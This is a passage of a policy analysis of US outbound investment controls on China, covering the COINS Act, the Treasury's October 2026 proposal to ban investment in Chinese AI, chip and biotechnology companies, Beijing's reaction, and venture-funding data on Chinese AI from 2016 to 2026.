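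China's decision makes later evidence harder to interpret. Bloomberg Law's *China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Acquisition of AI Firm Manus* (2026) predicted that the ruling would chill China's AI sector. An American firm that turned down a Chinese-founded start-up after April 2026 may have feared action by the Treasury, but it may equally have feared that Beijing would block a later sale.

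## The COINS Act and the rule proposed in October 2026

When the Treasury questioned Benchmark's investment in Manus, it was enforcing a programme based only on a presidential order. Congress put the programme into law in December 2025, and in October 2026 the Treasury proposed a much broader rule under that law.

### What Congress changed

The Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act became law on 18 December 2025 as part of the annual defence bill. Until then, a president could end the programme by revoking Biden's order. The Act adds the programme to the Defense Production Act of 1950, which also contains the legislation behind CFIUS, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). Another firm, Latham & Watkins, took the Act as a sign that both parties want outbound screening to be permanent. But the Act expires after seven years unless Congress renews it.

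The Act makes the bans easier to remove than the reporting requirement. Under the text reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 8521* (2025), the Treasury Secretary "may" ban deals in the most sensitive technologies but "shall" require investors to report those that remain legal. A future Secretary could therefore replace the bans with reporting requirements without new legislation, but would first have to invite public comment.

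The Act did not immediately change anything for investors, because the 2025 rule stays in force until the Treasury replaces it. The Act requires new regulations within 450 days, by 13 March 2027. It extends the programme to supercomputing and to hypersonic systems, which travel at least five times the speed of sound. The Secretary can add other technologies after consulting Congress and the public.

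The Act also adds Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela "under the regime of Nicolas Maduro" to the countries of concern. HSF Kramer doubts this matters much, because American sanctions already restrict investment in all of them, and Maduro has since lost power. Russia may be an exception. *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* (Wiseman and Tang, 2026) reports that President Trump waived sanctions on Russia after a diesel deal, days before the Treasury published its proposal. If sanctions loosen further, the outbound rule could become the main barrier to American investment in Russian technology companies.

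Several provisions should help investors. The Treasury must set up a process that lets investors ask in confidence whether a planned deal would fall under the ban. Benchmark had no such process in 2025. The Treasury must also consider whether investors disclosed their own violations, and it bears the burden of proof in enforcement cases. Skadden's *US Treasury’s ‘Reverse CFIUS’ Authority Is Codified and Some Restrictions Are Clarified* (2026) expects the Treasury's advice to be narrow in practice. It also reports that Congress authorised up to $150 million for the programme, while the Treasury requested less than $10 million and seven new staff.

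The Treasury may also publish a database of Chinese and other companies that work on the covered technologies. This would save investors some research, but many funds would probably avoid every company in the database, including those in which investment is legal if reported. The database would not be exhaustive, so a company missing from it could still work on the covered technologies.

The Act should produce better data on notifications, because it requires annual reports to Congress that list each one and summarise them by technology and country. The first is due by 18 June 2027. The reports must be unclassified apart from an optional annex, although confidentiality rules may keep some details out. Even without those details, the totals would show chips and AI separately, unlike the Treasury's figure of about 100 notifications.

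### Section 804 and the allies

Biden's order told officials to discuss the risks of outbound investment with allies. Section 804 of the amended Defense Production Act, which is section 4584 of title 50 of the US Code, goes further. The Treasury, working with the State and Commerce Departments, should encourage allies "to develop similar mechanisms of their own". Officials should also:

- coordinate procedures with allied governments so that the American rules work and investors comply with them;
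- set up ways to share information about investments and trends once those procedures exist;
- draw up a strategy for getting allies to adopt comparable bans and reporting rules, and consider offering them technical help.

The word "should" leaves officials some freedom on all of this. The section firmly requires only a report to Congress, which the Secretary "shall" submit within a year of the new regulations and then annually for four years. *§4584 Multilateral Engagement and Coordination* requires the report to discuss the strategy and its results, list the countries to target, and describe what is stopping allies from adopting comparable rules.

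The strategy is due 180 days after the regulations that implement the Act. If the Treasury issues the regulations on the last permitted day, the strategy is due on 9 September 2027 and the first report in March 2028. Neither was due by early December 2026. The Act does not require the Treasury to publish the strategy or the report, so an early draft could exist without outsiders knowing. This order is odd for a policy that depends on allies, because American investors will probably face the new restrictions months before the plan for persuading other countries to adopt them is due.

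Under the section, officials are also supposed to encourage only allied mechanisms whose "exclusive purpose" is to keep countries of concern from developing prohibited technologies. The European review and the Korean and Taiwanese controls have a different main aim, which is to keep a country's own technology from leaking. The stated purpose also does not cover protecting American companies from foreign competitors, although Rhodium Group expects that concern to drive much of the pressure on allies.

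The Act also lets the Treasury share investors' filings with allied governments where national security requires it, which may do more to persuade them. A filing might show that a London fund had joined an American one in buying shares in a Chinese chip company. Britain and the European Commission have both said they lack this kind of evidence.

### What the proposal would change

The Treasury published its proposal on 22 October 2026. It would replace Part 850 of the regulations, in force since January 2025, with a new Part 851. Part 850 would still apply to deals made while it was in force.

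| | 2025 rule | October 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | China, including Hong Kong and Macau | The same, plus Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia |
| AI | Ban, report or no duty, depending on the system's purpose and training | Ban on investing in developers of any AI system |
| Chips | Ban for advanced chips and chipmaking tools, report for other chips | Longer list of banned products, report for all other chips |
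| Biotechnology | Not covered | Ban covering much of the industry |
| Blacklists that turn a reportable deal into a banned one | Entity List and certain others | Also the Pentagon's 1260H list and a forthcoming biotechnology list |
| Ties that make a company Chinese | Headquarters or main place of management in China, or at least half Chinese-owned | Also main business activities in China, or a Chinese person able to direct its management |
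| American executives of foreign companies | Must stay out of deals that Americans may not make | Must also report notifiable deals that they direct |
| Smallest direct investment covered | No minimum | Above $50,000 |

Law firms disagree about how big a change the proposed rule is. Wiley's *Treasury’s Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech and AI Prohibitions* (2026) describes the changes in scope as modest, while WilmerHale calls the expansion significant. WilmerHale's description seems more accurate. The proposal would keep the structure of bans and reports, but it would ban a large number of AI deals that are now legal and add an industry that the programme has never covered.

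#### AI

The proposal uses President Trump's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence", but the ban does not depend on how capable a system is. According to Rhodium Group, the definition includes anything that runs on a model, such as agent software, industrial robots, self-driving vehicles and drones. Rhodium says the Treasury dropped the computing thresholds because the technology is advancing too fast for a single benchmark to distinguish advanced models.

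Under the 2025 rule, an American could invest in the developers of the two smaller invented models described earlier after reporting the deal. The proposal would bar investment in the developers of all three models, and in a Chinese company that makes a translation app with a model far too small to meet any of the old thresholds. Amidi's unreported $92,478 investment in Noematrix exceeds the proposed $50,000 minimum, so reporting such a deal would presumably no longer make it legal.

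The change would also remove the question of whose computation to count, a question that might have decided the Manus case. But it may not settle whether building a product on other firms' models counts as developing AI. If the final rule keeps the current test, a future investor in Benchmark's position could still use part of the same defence.

#### Chips

The new bans would cover high-bandwidth memory, which supplies AI processors with data, and radiation-hardened chips, which work in space and near nuclear material. They would also cover inputs for deep-ultraviolet lithography, the printing process behind all but the most advanced chips. More companies that work with materials such as silicon carbide and gallium nitride would be off-limits too.

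Another group of bans covers technology for AI data centres, where chips increasingly exchange data as light rather than electrical signals. Americans would no longer be able to invest in Chinese makers of photonic chips, optical components or co-packaged optics, which put the optical parts next to the processor. They could still invest in Chinese makers of supercomputer interconnects if they reported the investment.

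The proposal may relax one part of the 2025 rule, which bans investment in makers of equipment for mass-producing chips, whether the chips are old or new. Rhodium lists equipment for older types of chip among the areas where investors would only have to notify the Treasury under the proposal.

#### Biotechnology

Congress let the Treasury decide whether to include biotechnology. Rhodium had expected the Treasury to require only reports at first, to learn about the risks, and to ban at most a few niches with clear military uses. The Treasury instead proposed a ban that covers using biological systems to make medicines, vaccines, biofuels, toxins and explosives. WilmerHale's summary also lists brain-computer interfaces and "bio-cement". Rhodium points out that most of these bans have no technical limits.

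According to Wiley, the Treasury's reasons include the spread of biological weapons, danger to American supply chains, and Chinese progress in technologies with military or surveillance uses. These concerns are serious, but they do not obviously justify banning investment in an ordinary vaccine company. The 2025 rule handled a similar problem in chips by requiring investors to report investments in ordinary chips and banning investment only in advanced ones.

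The ban applies to investment, not to all business with Chinese laboratories. Liu (2026), in *Treasury sweeps biotech into proposed COINS Act restrictions*, reports that large drug companies could still license medicines from China. An American company could therefore pay a Shanghai laboratory $500 million for the rights to a cancer drug but could not buy $1 million of its shares. This distinction makes sense if the danger comes from the help that owners give a company, but makes very little sense if it comes from the money. Allowing licensing also weakens the worry that American drug companies will lose access to Chinese discoveries while European ones keep it, since licensing is one of the main ways to get that access.

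#### Which companies count as Chinese

Under the proposal, a company would count as Chinese if a Chinese citizen, company or government body can direct its management through votes, a contract or other means. It would also count if its main business activities are in China, wherever its formal headquarters are. Rhodium Group thinks these tests are probably a response to Manus's move to Singapore and expects them to cover many Chinese biotechnology firms registered in the Cayman Islands.

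The proposal could also cover companies that most people would not consider Chinese. Suppose a Chinese citizen founds a company in London that makes software for reading X-rays. The founder owns 30 percent and has a contractual right to choose the chief executive. British and American investors own the rest, and the company has no business in China. The 2025 rule does not apply, because the company is run from London and is mostly owned by non-Chinese investors. Under the proposal as Rhodium describes it, the founder's right to choose the chief executive might be enough for the company to count as Chinese, and its software would count as AI. American investors could then be barred from its next funding round.

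The US Treasury may not intend this result, and the final rule could exclude it. British ministers who hope to attract both Chinese researchers and American capital would have good reason to ask whether it will.

The Act is narrower than the 2025 rule in one respect. At present, a German company, for example, counts as a covered foreign person if more than half its revenue comes from a Chinese chip business in which it holds a stake. The law firm Pillsbury notes that the Act replaces this financial test with the one based on direction or control. But HSF Kramer warned in March 2026 that the new regulations might cover such parent companies again.

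#### Americans who work for foreign companies

In the earlier example, an American manager at a Paris venture firm considers buying shares in a Beijing company that designs ordinary phone chips. Under the 2025 rule, the manager has no duties. Under the proposal, a manager who helped direct the deal would have to report it to the Treasury afterward. The report might contain commercial information that the French firm wants to keep private and has no duty to give to any government.

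The simplest solution for the French firm is to exclude the manager from every deal that might need a report, or to hire someone who is not a US person instead. Rhodium Group expects the new duty to complicate recusals, partly because executives must learn enough about a deal to know whether to recuse themselves.

The Act does relax one current duty. According to Sidley (2026), Americans will no longer have to stay out of a foreign investor's decision to join a foreign fund as a limited partner. An American who manages money for a Norwegian pension fund could then help it choose a Luxembourg venture fund that buys Chinese chip companies.

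### The future of the exception for designated allies

Congress did not write the exception for designated allied countries into the Act. The list of excepted transactions in Counsel Stack's *50 U.S.C. § 4589* includes listed shares, small fund stakes and bank lending, but not deals involving a country with similar rules. The nearest provision lets the Secretary exempt "any category of transactions" in the national interest.

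The Treasury could use that power to keep the exception, for example by deciding that deals involving Japanese investors are in the national interest because Japan has adopted comparable restrictions. The Treasury also says that the proposal keeps definitions and concepts from the 2025 rule where they are consistent with the Act, and nothing in the Act clearly conflicts with the exception. But Congress did not require an exception for allies, so this one may not survive in the final rule. Section 850.501(g) stays in force until that rule appears.

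Losing the exception would not affect allies today, since the Treasury appears never to have designated any country. It could still weaken the strategy under section 804, because officials would be asking governments to restrict their own investors without being able to promise the one concession that the 2025 rule reserved for governments that did so. The exception would be worth more to allies under a broad ban, because it would open more deals to their American partners, but the Treasury would be more reluctant to grant it for the same reason.

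### American reactions

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the aim was to stop adversaries "from using U.S. investment to develop critical technologies" (Stan, 2026, *Outbound investment rule widens US curbs on China AI and chip deals*). Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, told the Associated Press that the proposal "sends an important signal to markets" that Washington is watching where American capital goes and what it helps to build.

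Singleton's comment describes what investors might learn from the proposal, and is not evidence that any of them changed their plans. Investors have known since 2023 that the government is watching, but the proposal gives them new information about how far the restrictions may reach. Rhodium is more direct, and thinks the proposal should give pause to companies that saw Trump's deals with Beijing as permission to form partnerships in Chinese AI, robotics, chips and biotechnology.

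Jason Chipman, a lawyer at WilmerHale, told Wiseman and Tang that companies would need more substantial compliance programmes. Ryan Majerus, a former trade official now at the law firm King & Spalding, called the proposal "just the first step in a fairly long process" and expected it to end in stronger enforcement. In *Treasury Coins Act Proposal Brings Biotech into Outbound Investment Restrictions*, MichBio, a trade association for Michigan's life science companies, raised questions about compliance, international partnerships and financing.

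Investors could base some objections on the Act itself, which tells the Treasury to choose, as far as practicable, the "least burdensome alternative" that achieves its goals. A flat ban on AI investment requires little paperwork, because investors no longer need to estimate how much computation went into a model. But it places a much larger burden on anyone who wanted to make a harmless investment. An investor could argue that a higher computing threshold, or a reporting rule for civilian AI, would be less burdensome and still address the military risk. The Treasury would probably answer that it cannot reliably tell civilian AI from military AI, since the same model can often serve both uses.

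Allied governments and foreign companies had until 7 December to file comments. Their views on designation and the control test would be especially useful because those parts of the proposal affect them most directly. The Treasury publishes comments, but a government that objects may prefer to do so privately.

### Beijing's protest and its own restrictions

On 24 October, China's commerce ministry urged Washington to abandon the proposal, warned of damage to economic ties and hinted at countermeasures, according to The News International's *China calls on US to drop proposed expansion of outbound investment restrictions* (2026).

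China is also restricting its own outbound investment. Lawyers at Freshfields write in Law360's *China's New Outbound Investment Rule Reshapes Deal Risk* that a new Chinese regulation introduces a broad national security review of investment abroad. Its penalties include personal liability, and the lawyers advise foreign companies to look more closely at partners with Chinese ties. Rhodium Group describes Beijing as building up its outbound restrictions in parallel with Washington's, which suggests they are not simply retaliation for the October proposal.

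Unlike the American rules, the Chinese ones give Beijing more control over the capital and technology that leave its own country. Together, the two could still affect a start-up like Manus. If its Chinese founders moved to Singapore to attract American money, the United States might still treat it as a Chinese company under the proposed control test. The move itself might also need Beijing's approval, depending on how officials apply the new regulation. Under the rules of early 2025, moving was a plausible way for such a company to serve both markets, but it is becoming much less reliable.

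The hint of countermeasures may also add to the fear of retaliation that probably already discourages Japan and South Korea from restricting their investors.

### Does a broad ban send a clearer signal?

A broad ban is clearer in that investors need fewer facts to apply it. Under the 2025 rule, an American fund needs details of a Chinese AI company's training runs and customers, which the company may refuse to give. Under the proposal, the fund mostly needs to know whether the company develops AI, which is usually obvious from its website.

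Companies at the edge of the definition would then be hard to classify. A Chinese online shop might train its own software to recommend products, and a maker of factory equipment might add a vision model to its machines. If anything that runs on a model counts as AI, both could be off-limits. As more companies build such software, the ban would cover a growing share of the Chinese economy without any change in the rule.

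Greater clarity does not necessarily mean a larger signalling effect, which covers only changes beyond what the law requires. Suppose Americans are considering 100 investments in Chinese AI companies. These invented figures show what might happen under each rule:

| | 2025 rule | Flat ban |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal deals | 10, all dropped | 100, all dropped |
| Reportable deals | 30, of which investors drop 15 | 0 |
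| Deals with no duties | 60, of which investors drop 6 | 0 |
| All dropped deals | 31 | 100 |
| Legal deals dropped (chilling effect) | 21 | 0 |

The flat ban stops more than three times as many deals, but it has no chilling effect on AI companies because it leaves no legal deals with them for investors to avoid. Any chilling effect would have to appear in other sectors. An investor who saw civilian AI go from acceptable in 2023 to forbidden in 2026 might reasonably start to worry about Chinese battery companies, although no American investment rule covers them.

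The months before the final rule are the best time to look for a signalling effect, as they were after Biden's order. Some investors will avoid Chinese AI for the same reasons as in 2023. But this time others have a reason to hurry, because the proposal is not retroactive and a deal that closes in January 2027 would fall under the milder 2025 rule. A rise in American investment over the winter would therefore not show that investors had ignored the announcement.

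The signal's effect also depends on whether investors believe it. The Treasury asked for only a small budget and issued its first fine 21 months after the programme began. The administration has also agreed to discuss investment with Beijing through a joint board. Investors may conclude that the final rule will be softer than the proposal, or that a future trade deal will weaken it. Rhodium argues instead that competition over technology limits how far Trump will bargain with China. The final rule will be a good test of that view, because the Treasury can still narrow the AI and biotechnology bans.

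### The cost to allied support

In 2023 Freshfields thought the administration had kept its plans narrow partly so that other countries could copy them. The proposed rule is broader and loses much of that advantage. EU governments have said any measures should be proportionate and targeted, and it is hard to describe a ban on investing in every Chinese AI company in those terms.

In the earlier example of four allies, joint withdrawal from China was worthwhile because each ally lost 3 and gained 4, or 1 from each withdrawal. Now suppose that matching the broader American ban doubles the cost to 6, because investors must also give up civilian AI and drug companies. The result depends on how much extra security the allies get:

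- If the benefit from each withdrawal rises only to 1.2, each ally gains 4.8 and loses 6. Cooperation no longer pays, even if everyone joins.
- If the benefit also doubles, to 2, each ally gains 8 and loses 6. Cooperation is then worth more than it was before.

The break-even benefit is 1.5. An ally may believe the true figure is higher if it accepts the Treasury's view that no threshold can separate harmless AI models from dangerous ones. An ally that thinks most Chinese AI start-ups sell ordinary software will put the figure lower. Neither Britain nor the European Commission has found much evidence of risk, even from the more sensitive deals.

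The broad approach has some advantages. A small ministry can enforce a simple ban more easily than one that depends on computing power. Biotechnology was also among the four areas the European Commission named as most sensitive in 2023, so including it might interest European officials more than the original American list did. But the Commission dropped most of biotechnology from the 2025 review.

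An ally could also copy only the 2025 rule, with its thresholds and narrower list of technologies. Section 804 calls for "comparable" mechanisms, which need not be identical. Copying the 2025 rule would address the most obvious military risks but not American worries about foreign competitors.

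## What happened to foreign capital in Chinese AI and chip companies

The effect a broader American ban could still have depends partly on how much American money is left in Chinese AI companies. The available measures suggest there is far less than in 2018 or 2021, and that most of the decline came before Biden signed his order in August 2023.

### The series from 2016 to 2026

The most useful figures come from two notes by the data company PitchBook. *Where Capital Is Flowing in China's AI Market* (Tng and George, 2026) adds up all venture capital rounds in Chinese AI companies. *Examining US Investments in China* (Navas and Gao, 2023) counts rounds with at least one American investor, and its series ends on 12 July 2023, four weeks before the order.

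| $ billion | AI, all investors | AI chips, all investors | AI, with an American investor | Chips of any kind, with an American investor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 5.6 | 0.0 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| 2017 | 11.5 | 0.2 | 5.5 | 0.2 |
| 2018 | 17.9 | 0.3 | 7.6 | 0.3 |
| 2019 | 10.6 | 0.2 | 2.8 | 0.7 |
| 2020 | 16.5 | 1.4 | 9.9 | 1.8 |
| 2021 | 23.3 | 2.3 | 8.5 | 2.9 |
| 2022 | 12.1 | 1.2 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| 2023 | 7.8 | 1.1 | 0.3 (to 12 July) | 0.3 (to 12 July) |
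| 2024 | 11.0 | 0.8 | – | – |
| 2025 | 10.5 | 1.6 | – | – |
| 2026 (to 12 April) | 9.1 | 0.1 | – | – |

These are the full values of the rounds, as in CSET's count, so the American columns overstate what Americans themselves invested.

Investment in Chinese AI fell by two thirds between 2021 and 2023. It rose by about 40 percent in 2024, the first full year after the order, and stayed near that level in 2025. Chinese AI companies raised almost as much in the first 102 days of 2026 as in all of 2025. Their share of all venture investment in China also rose, from 11.7 percent in 2023 to 19.6 percent in 2025. Any deterrent effect on American investors was therefore too small to stop total investment from growing.

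Funding fell much more sharply for younger companies. Early-stage deals, which include the Series A and B rounds that follow seed funding, fell 68 percent, from $10.4 billion in 2021 to $3.3 billion in 2025, while all other AI rounds together fell about 44 percent. PitchBook's early-stage category includes a $1 billion round that the model developer Moonshot AI raised in February 2024, and a few rounds that large can hide a steeper fall among ordinary young companies.

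Investment in AI chip companies kept falling until 2024, then doubled in 2025. That was the first year of the American ban on investing in advanced chip designers, so most of the new money presumably came from outside the United States.

Other data companies give very different totals. Yicai Global's *China's AI Funding Exceeds 2025 Total in First Half* (2026) cites the Chinese data provider ITjuzi, which counted more than 300 billion yuan ($44.7 billion) of AI funding in the first half of 2026. That is over four times PitchBook's figure for all of 2025. Both providers recorded a boom in 2026, but combining their figures into one series would greatly exaggerate it.

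### How large was the American share?

According to the two PitchBook notes, rounds with an American investor made up 36 percent of Chinese AI investment by value in 2021, close to CSET's 37 percent for 2015 to 2021. But Tng and George say the share of rounds with any foreign investor peaked at only 9 to 10 percent between 2018 and 2021. The share for all foreign investors can't be smaller than the share for Americans, so the notes must define investors differently.

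Navas and Gao count American firms' offices in China as American. The 2026 note probably treats many firms based in China as domestic, whatever their origins. If so, the same investment by Sequoia's old Chinese arm would be American in one series and Chinese in the other. The 2026 note's foreign share of 7.1 percent for 2025 therefore can't be compared with the earlier 36 percent to measure a decline.

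The splits at Sequoia and GGV create a similar problem. A database that classifies investors by their parent company may stop counting HongShan as American, even though American institutions still supply much of its money. HongShan is large enough to affect the overall trend. American firms raised $11.0 billion for Chinese venture funds in 2022, the most in Navas and Gao's series, but excluding HongShan, the amount had fallen fairly steadily since 2018.

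Three other measures, covering start-ups in all industries, also fell steeply:

- Rhodium Group estimates that American venture investment in China fell from $14.4 billion in 2018 to $1.27 billion in 2022. PitchBook's figure for rounds with an American investor in 2022 is $14.5 billion, more than eleven times as much, presumably because Rhodium tries to count only the American contribution.
- The data company Dealroom estimates that Americans supplied over 20 percent of Chinese start-up funding in 2017 and 2018 but less than 2 percent in the first quarter of 2025, according to China Innovation Watch's *China's tech VC squeeze widens* (2025).
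- The data provider Shanghai DZH puts the share from all foreign investors at roughly 50 percent in 2018 and just over 10 percent in the first eight months of 2025. KrASIA's *Beijing takes the reins of dollar-starved unicorns* reports these figures.

Dealroom's 2 percent covers a single quarter, the first in which the American rule was in force, so some of the decline may come from investors obeying the law rather than responding to a signal. The figure also does not separate AI from other industries. Dealroom counted only $6.9 billion of funding in that quarter, while Shanghai DZH's figures imply roughly $60 billion in eight months, so the two providers clearly cover different deals.

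### Most of the fall came before the order

The American series is most useful for comparing industries. Subtracting AI and chips from the total for all industries leaves a rough total for companies that the order would not cover. The third column below annualizes the figures for the period to 12 July 2023.

| Rounds with an American investor | 2021 | 2022 | 2023, annual rate | Change, 2021–22 | Change, 2022–23 |
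|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | $8.5bn | $2.6bn | $0.6bn | −69% | −78% |
| Chips | $2.9bn | $2.2bn | $0.6bn | −24% | −74% |
| All other industries | $34.0bn | $9.7bn | $4.9bn | −71% | −49% |

By July 2023, AI funding rounds with an American investor were about 93 percent below their 2021 level, and chip rounds were about 80 percent below. The order came too late to cause these declines. Investors' expectation of an order might have caused some of the decline, but in 2022 American-backed AI investment fell no faster than investment in other industries, and chip investment fell much more slowly. If fear of outbound restrictions had been the main reason for that year's decline, AI and chip investment should have fallen faster than investment in other industries.

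Foreign investment in Chinese AI and chip companies fell more than investment elsewhere in the first half of 2023. Investors widely expected an order by then, so the larger fall may be a signalling effect that came before the announcement. But the October 2022 export controls on advanced chips affected the same industries. The gap is also smaller when measured by the number of deals, which fell at an annual rate of about 61 percent in AI, 55 percent in chips and 47 percent elsewhere. The figures are rough because PitchBook often learns of deals late, and a company that makes AI chips may be counted in both the AI and chip totals.

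American limited partners were also making fewer commitments to Chinese venture funds before the order. Navas and Gao counted 107 in 2018 and 31 in 2022.

S&P Global's *US-backed funding rounds in China fall to lowest in a decade* (2024) has the best figures for the period just after the order. Rounds with American venture investors totaled $8.26 billion in 2022, $3.93 billion in 2023, and $280 million in the first quarter of 2024. The number of deals fell less sharply, from an average of 29 a quarter in 2023 to 21 in that quarter.

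These data do not clearly show a chilling effect. Technology, media and telecommunications companies raised 40 percent of the 2022 total but only $653 million in 2023, a fall of about 80 percent. Investment in all other industries fell by only about 34 percent, but more than half of their 2023 total came from one $2 billion round for the online clothing company Shein. Without that round, the fall outside technology would be about 74 percent, close to the fall in technology. More than half of 2023 had also passed before Biden signed the order.

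### Other reasons to leave

Investors had at least five other reasons to retreat in these years:

- **Beijing's crackdown.** From late 2020 the Chinese government imposed new antitrust and data rules on technology companies and investigated several of the largest. In 2021 it stopped the ride-hailing company DiDi from registering new users, days after DiDi had listed in New York.
- **Closed listings.** About 18 Chinese start-ups a year listed in the United States between 2018 and 2021, but only three did in 2022. Hong Kong was no substitute at the time, because listings there fell from $74.1 billion in 2021 to $2.8 billion in 2022, by Navas and Gao's count.
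- **Slow growth.** Several large banks cut their forecasts for China in 2023, citing the property slump and weak demand for exports.
- **Higher interest rates.** The US Federal Reserve raised its main rate from near zero in March 2022 to above 5 percent by mid-2023. An American pension fund could then earn a decent return on government bonds, without the risk of a Chinese start-up.
- **Export controls.** A Chinese AI company that can't buy the best chips is probably worth less to any investor, American or not. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes the October 2022 controls as a decisive shift towards targeting the computing power behind advanced AI.

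Chinese investors, who have no reason to follow US Treasury rules, also retreated, which suggests that these common causes mattered a good deal. Axios' *China's venture capital collapse* (2024) reports that both renminbi and foreign funds had pulled back. According to Science|Business' *China is turning away from a private-led system*, venture investment in China fell by another 32 percent in 2024, to $33 billion.

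TechNode's *No sign of tech war in China VC flows* (2020) found that American investment had fallen since 2018 in line with a general cooling of Chinese technology investment, although many people expected the trade war to have driven Americans away. Some of the investors interviewed for the article thought that politics would eventually affect investment.

*The Short-Run Effects of the Cybersecurity Law on Venture Capital Investment* (Liu, Sengstschmid and Dou, 2024) measures one of the Chinese causes, the Cybersecurity Law that China passed in 2016 and began to enforce in 2017. The paper compares changes in the venture investment that the law affected with changes elsewhere, and finds that the law had a sizeable negative effect. Because a Chinese law can reduce venture investment without any American measure, a fall in Chinese technology deals does not by itself show that US measures caused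 it.

### A comparison that could isolate the order

A convincing test needs both of the comparisons described earlier, between American and allied investors and between covered and other industries. Suppose researchers combined them and found these invented numbers of deals:

| | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americans, covered industries | 100 | 40 | −60% |
| Americans, other industries | 100 | 60 | −40% |
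| Allied investors, covered industries | 50 | 35 | −30% |
| Allied investors, other industries | 50 | 40 | −20% |

American investors' deals fell by 20 percentage points more in industries covered by the US order than in others. Some of that gap might come from export controls or a loss of interest in AI, which would affect allied investors too. The gap for allied investors was 10 points, so the order may have caused the other 10.

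This method controls for anything that deters all investors equally or affects one industry regardless of the investor's nationality, but not for causes that affect only Americans in those industries. The House committee's inquiry is an obvious example, since its letters went out three weeks before the order and concerned almost the same technologies.

Allied investors are also an imperfect control group. The method understates the order's full effect if the order made them cautious too, and overstates it if they took over deals that Americans had dropped, because part of the American gap would then come from deals that still happened, but with allied investors.

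Researchers would need to repeat the comparison for several dates, from the House bill of February 2022 to the final rule of October 2024. If investment fell after 2 January 2025, they could not distinguish compliance from any chilling effect unless they could separate banned deals from legal ones.

The same comparison around the October 2026 proposal would be even harder. In April 2026, Chinese officials told several private technology companies to reject American money unless the government had approved it, according to LatestLY's *China to Restrict US Investment in Domestic Technology Firms*, which cites Bloomberg. If American investors disappear from the data after that, Beijing may have turned them away.

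No published study appears to have made this comparison for the outbound order. *Contesting coercion*, by Pan, Liu and Chen, argues that the United States has pushed its investors to withdraw in order to restrict China's access to innovation networks. Its evidence comes from legal analysis, case studies and interviews, which can describe the pressure but can't measure how much investment it stopped.

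Bauerle Danzman (2024) reports in *Statement for the Record* that American investment in 2023, excluding new factories and offices, was 30 percent of its 2021 value. Yet Americans still supplied more than half of the foreign money in the same categories, and their position among foreign investors had not weakened even as Washington signalled more restrictions. If the order had frightened mainly American investors, their share of foreign investment should have fallen.

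This is fairly good evidence that the order did not have a large effect specific to American investors in 2023, though the data cover less than five months after it. The evidence does not rule out an effect on all foreign investors. A Japanese fund, for example, might have read the order as a warning about its own government's plans, or worried that it could no longer sell its stake in a Chinese start-up to an American buyer.

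Investors' accounts differ. In the International Bar Association's *Investment* (2023), one practitioner called the prospect of an American outbound programme a key factor, while another blamed worries about the recovery and geopolitics. After the order, only 16 percent of venture firms in a survey expected it to affect them significantly, and most had not yet read the proposal, according to Foreign Investment Watch's *Many VCs may be underestimating the full impact of outbound rule* (2023). A lawyer told the publication that firms had known restrictions were coming and had already begun to distance themselves from China.

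Misunderstanding of the rules may have deterred some investors. Navas and Gao wrote that any deal closed in the affected industries after 9 August 2023 would be void or have to be unwound. This was wrong, since Americans could legally make such deals until January 2025. A fund that believed this claim would have avoided legal deals because of a warning the Treasury never gave, which fits the definition of a chilling effect.

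### What American limits on inbound investment suggest

The closest American research is on foreign investment in the United States. In 2018 Congress let CFIUS review foreigners' minority stakes in start-ups that came with a board seat, access to technical information or influence over important decisions. *Should Governments Restrict Foreign Investments in Startups?* (Paine, Townsend and Xu, 2025) reviews studies of what followed.

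They conclude that start-ups do pass measurable knowledge to foreign investors, which gives some support to the idea that investment can transfer more than money. They also conclude that restricting the investors leaves the start-ups with less capital and harms the networks through which investors find each other and share deals. These effects reach American venture firms and start-ups that the law does not target.

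That last finding is the most relevant to China. If it applied there, some Chinese investors would also withdraw when Americans did, because they had relied on Americans to find deals or join funding rounds. Counting only the American money would then understate the total loss of investment.

There are good reasons not to apply the finding directly to the outbound rule. The 2018 law protects technology that a foreign investor might take from an American start-up, whereas the outbound rule is meant to stop an investor from helping a Chinese start-up. The inbound studies examine a law in force, so they can't show the effect of an announcement alone. And the United States has no equivalent of China's state investment funds, which may keep investing when private investors leave.

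Paine and colleagues' example of the problem is Kateeva, a Californian maker of equipment for printing display screens. American venture firms were reluctant to fund its expensive expansion, and in 2016 it raised $88 million in a round led by Chinese investors, including two large display makers. Its technology and manufacturing later appeared to move towards China. Without Chinese money, Kateeva might have kept its technology at home, but it might also have failed sooner.

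### Who replaced the Americans

The PitchBook totals show no sign that other investors immediately replaced the Americans. The amount raised in AI rounds without an American investor fell from about $14.8 billion in 2021 to $9.5 billion in 2022. Even in 2025, all AI rounds combined raised less than rounds without Americans had in 2021. Other investors seem to have replaced American capital on a large scale only in the 2026 boom, although this calculation combines two notes that may define AI slightly differently.

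#### Chinese state money

The Chinese state is the most important replacement for foreign capital. State-affiliated investors supplied over 90 percent of the capital committed to China's private-equity market in 2025, up from just under 79 percent in 2021, according to *How Beijing became China’s biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* (Chen 2026). Tng and George count more than 140 AI deals with government-linked investors in 2025, compared with fewer than ten per year before 2018.

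The two figures give very different impressions of how large the state's role is. Much state money goes first to privately managed funds, so the government can supply most of the capital and still be named in a minority of deals. The state's share can also rise without any new state money if private investors leave.

There is better evidence that state and private funds respond differently to political shocks. *Coming to the Rescue* (Chen, Gong and Li, 2022) compared Chinese industries by their exposure to the trade war with the United States. Independent venture funds invested less in the more exposed industries, partly because start-ups there had become less likely to reach a successful exit. Government funds kept investing at the same rate. The study ends before the outbound order and concerns tariffs rather than investment rules, but it suggests the state can partly stabilise an industry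 when private investors lose confidence.

State money has its own problems. In *Venture capital and its role in facilitating better development*, published in a journal of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Yuan (2025) criticises a poor division of labour between state and private investors in AI, a focus on short-term results, and a habit of rushing into fashionable fields and then rushing out. Chen reports that in July 2026 President Xi Jinping urged financial firms to "invest early, invest small". Small, early-stage deals are roughly where Chinese AI funding has weakened most.

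#### Gulf, European and Asian investors

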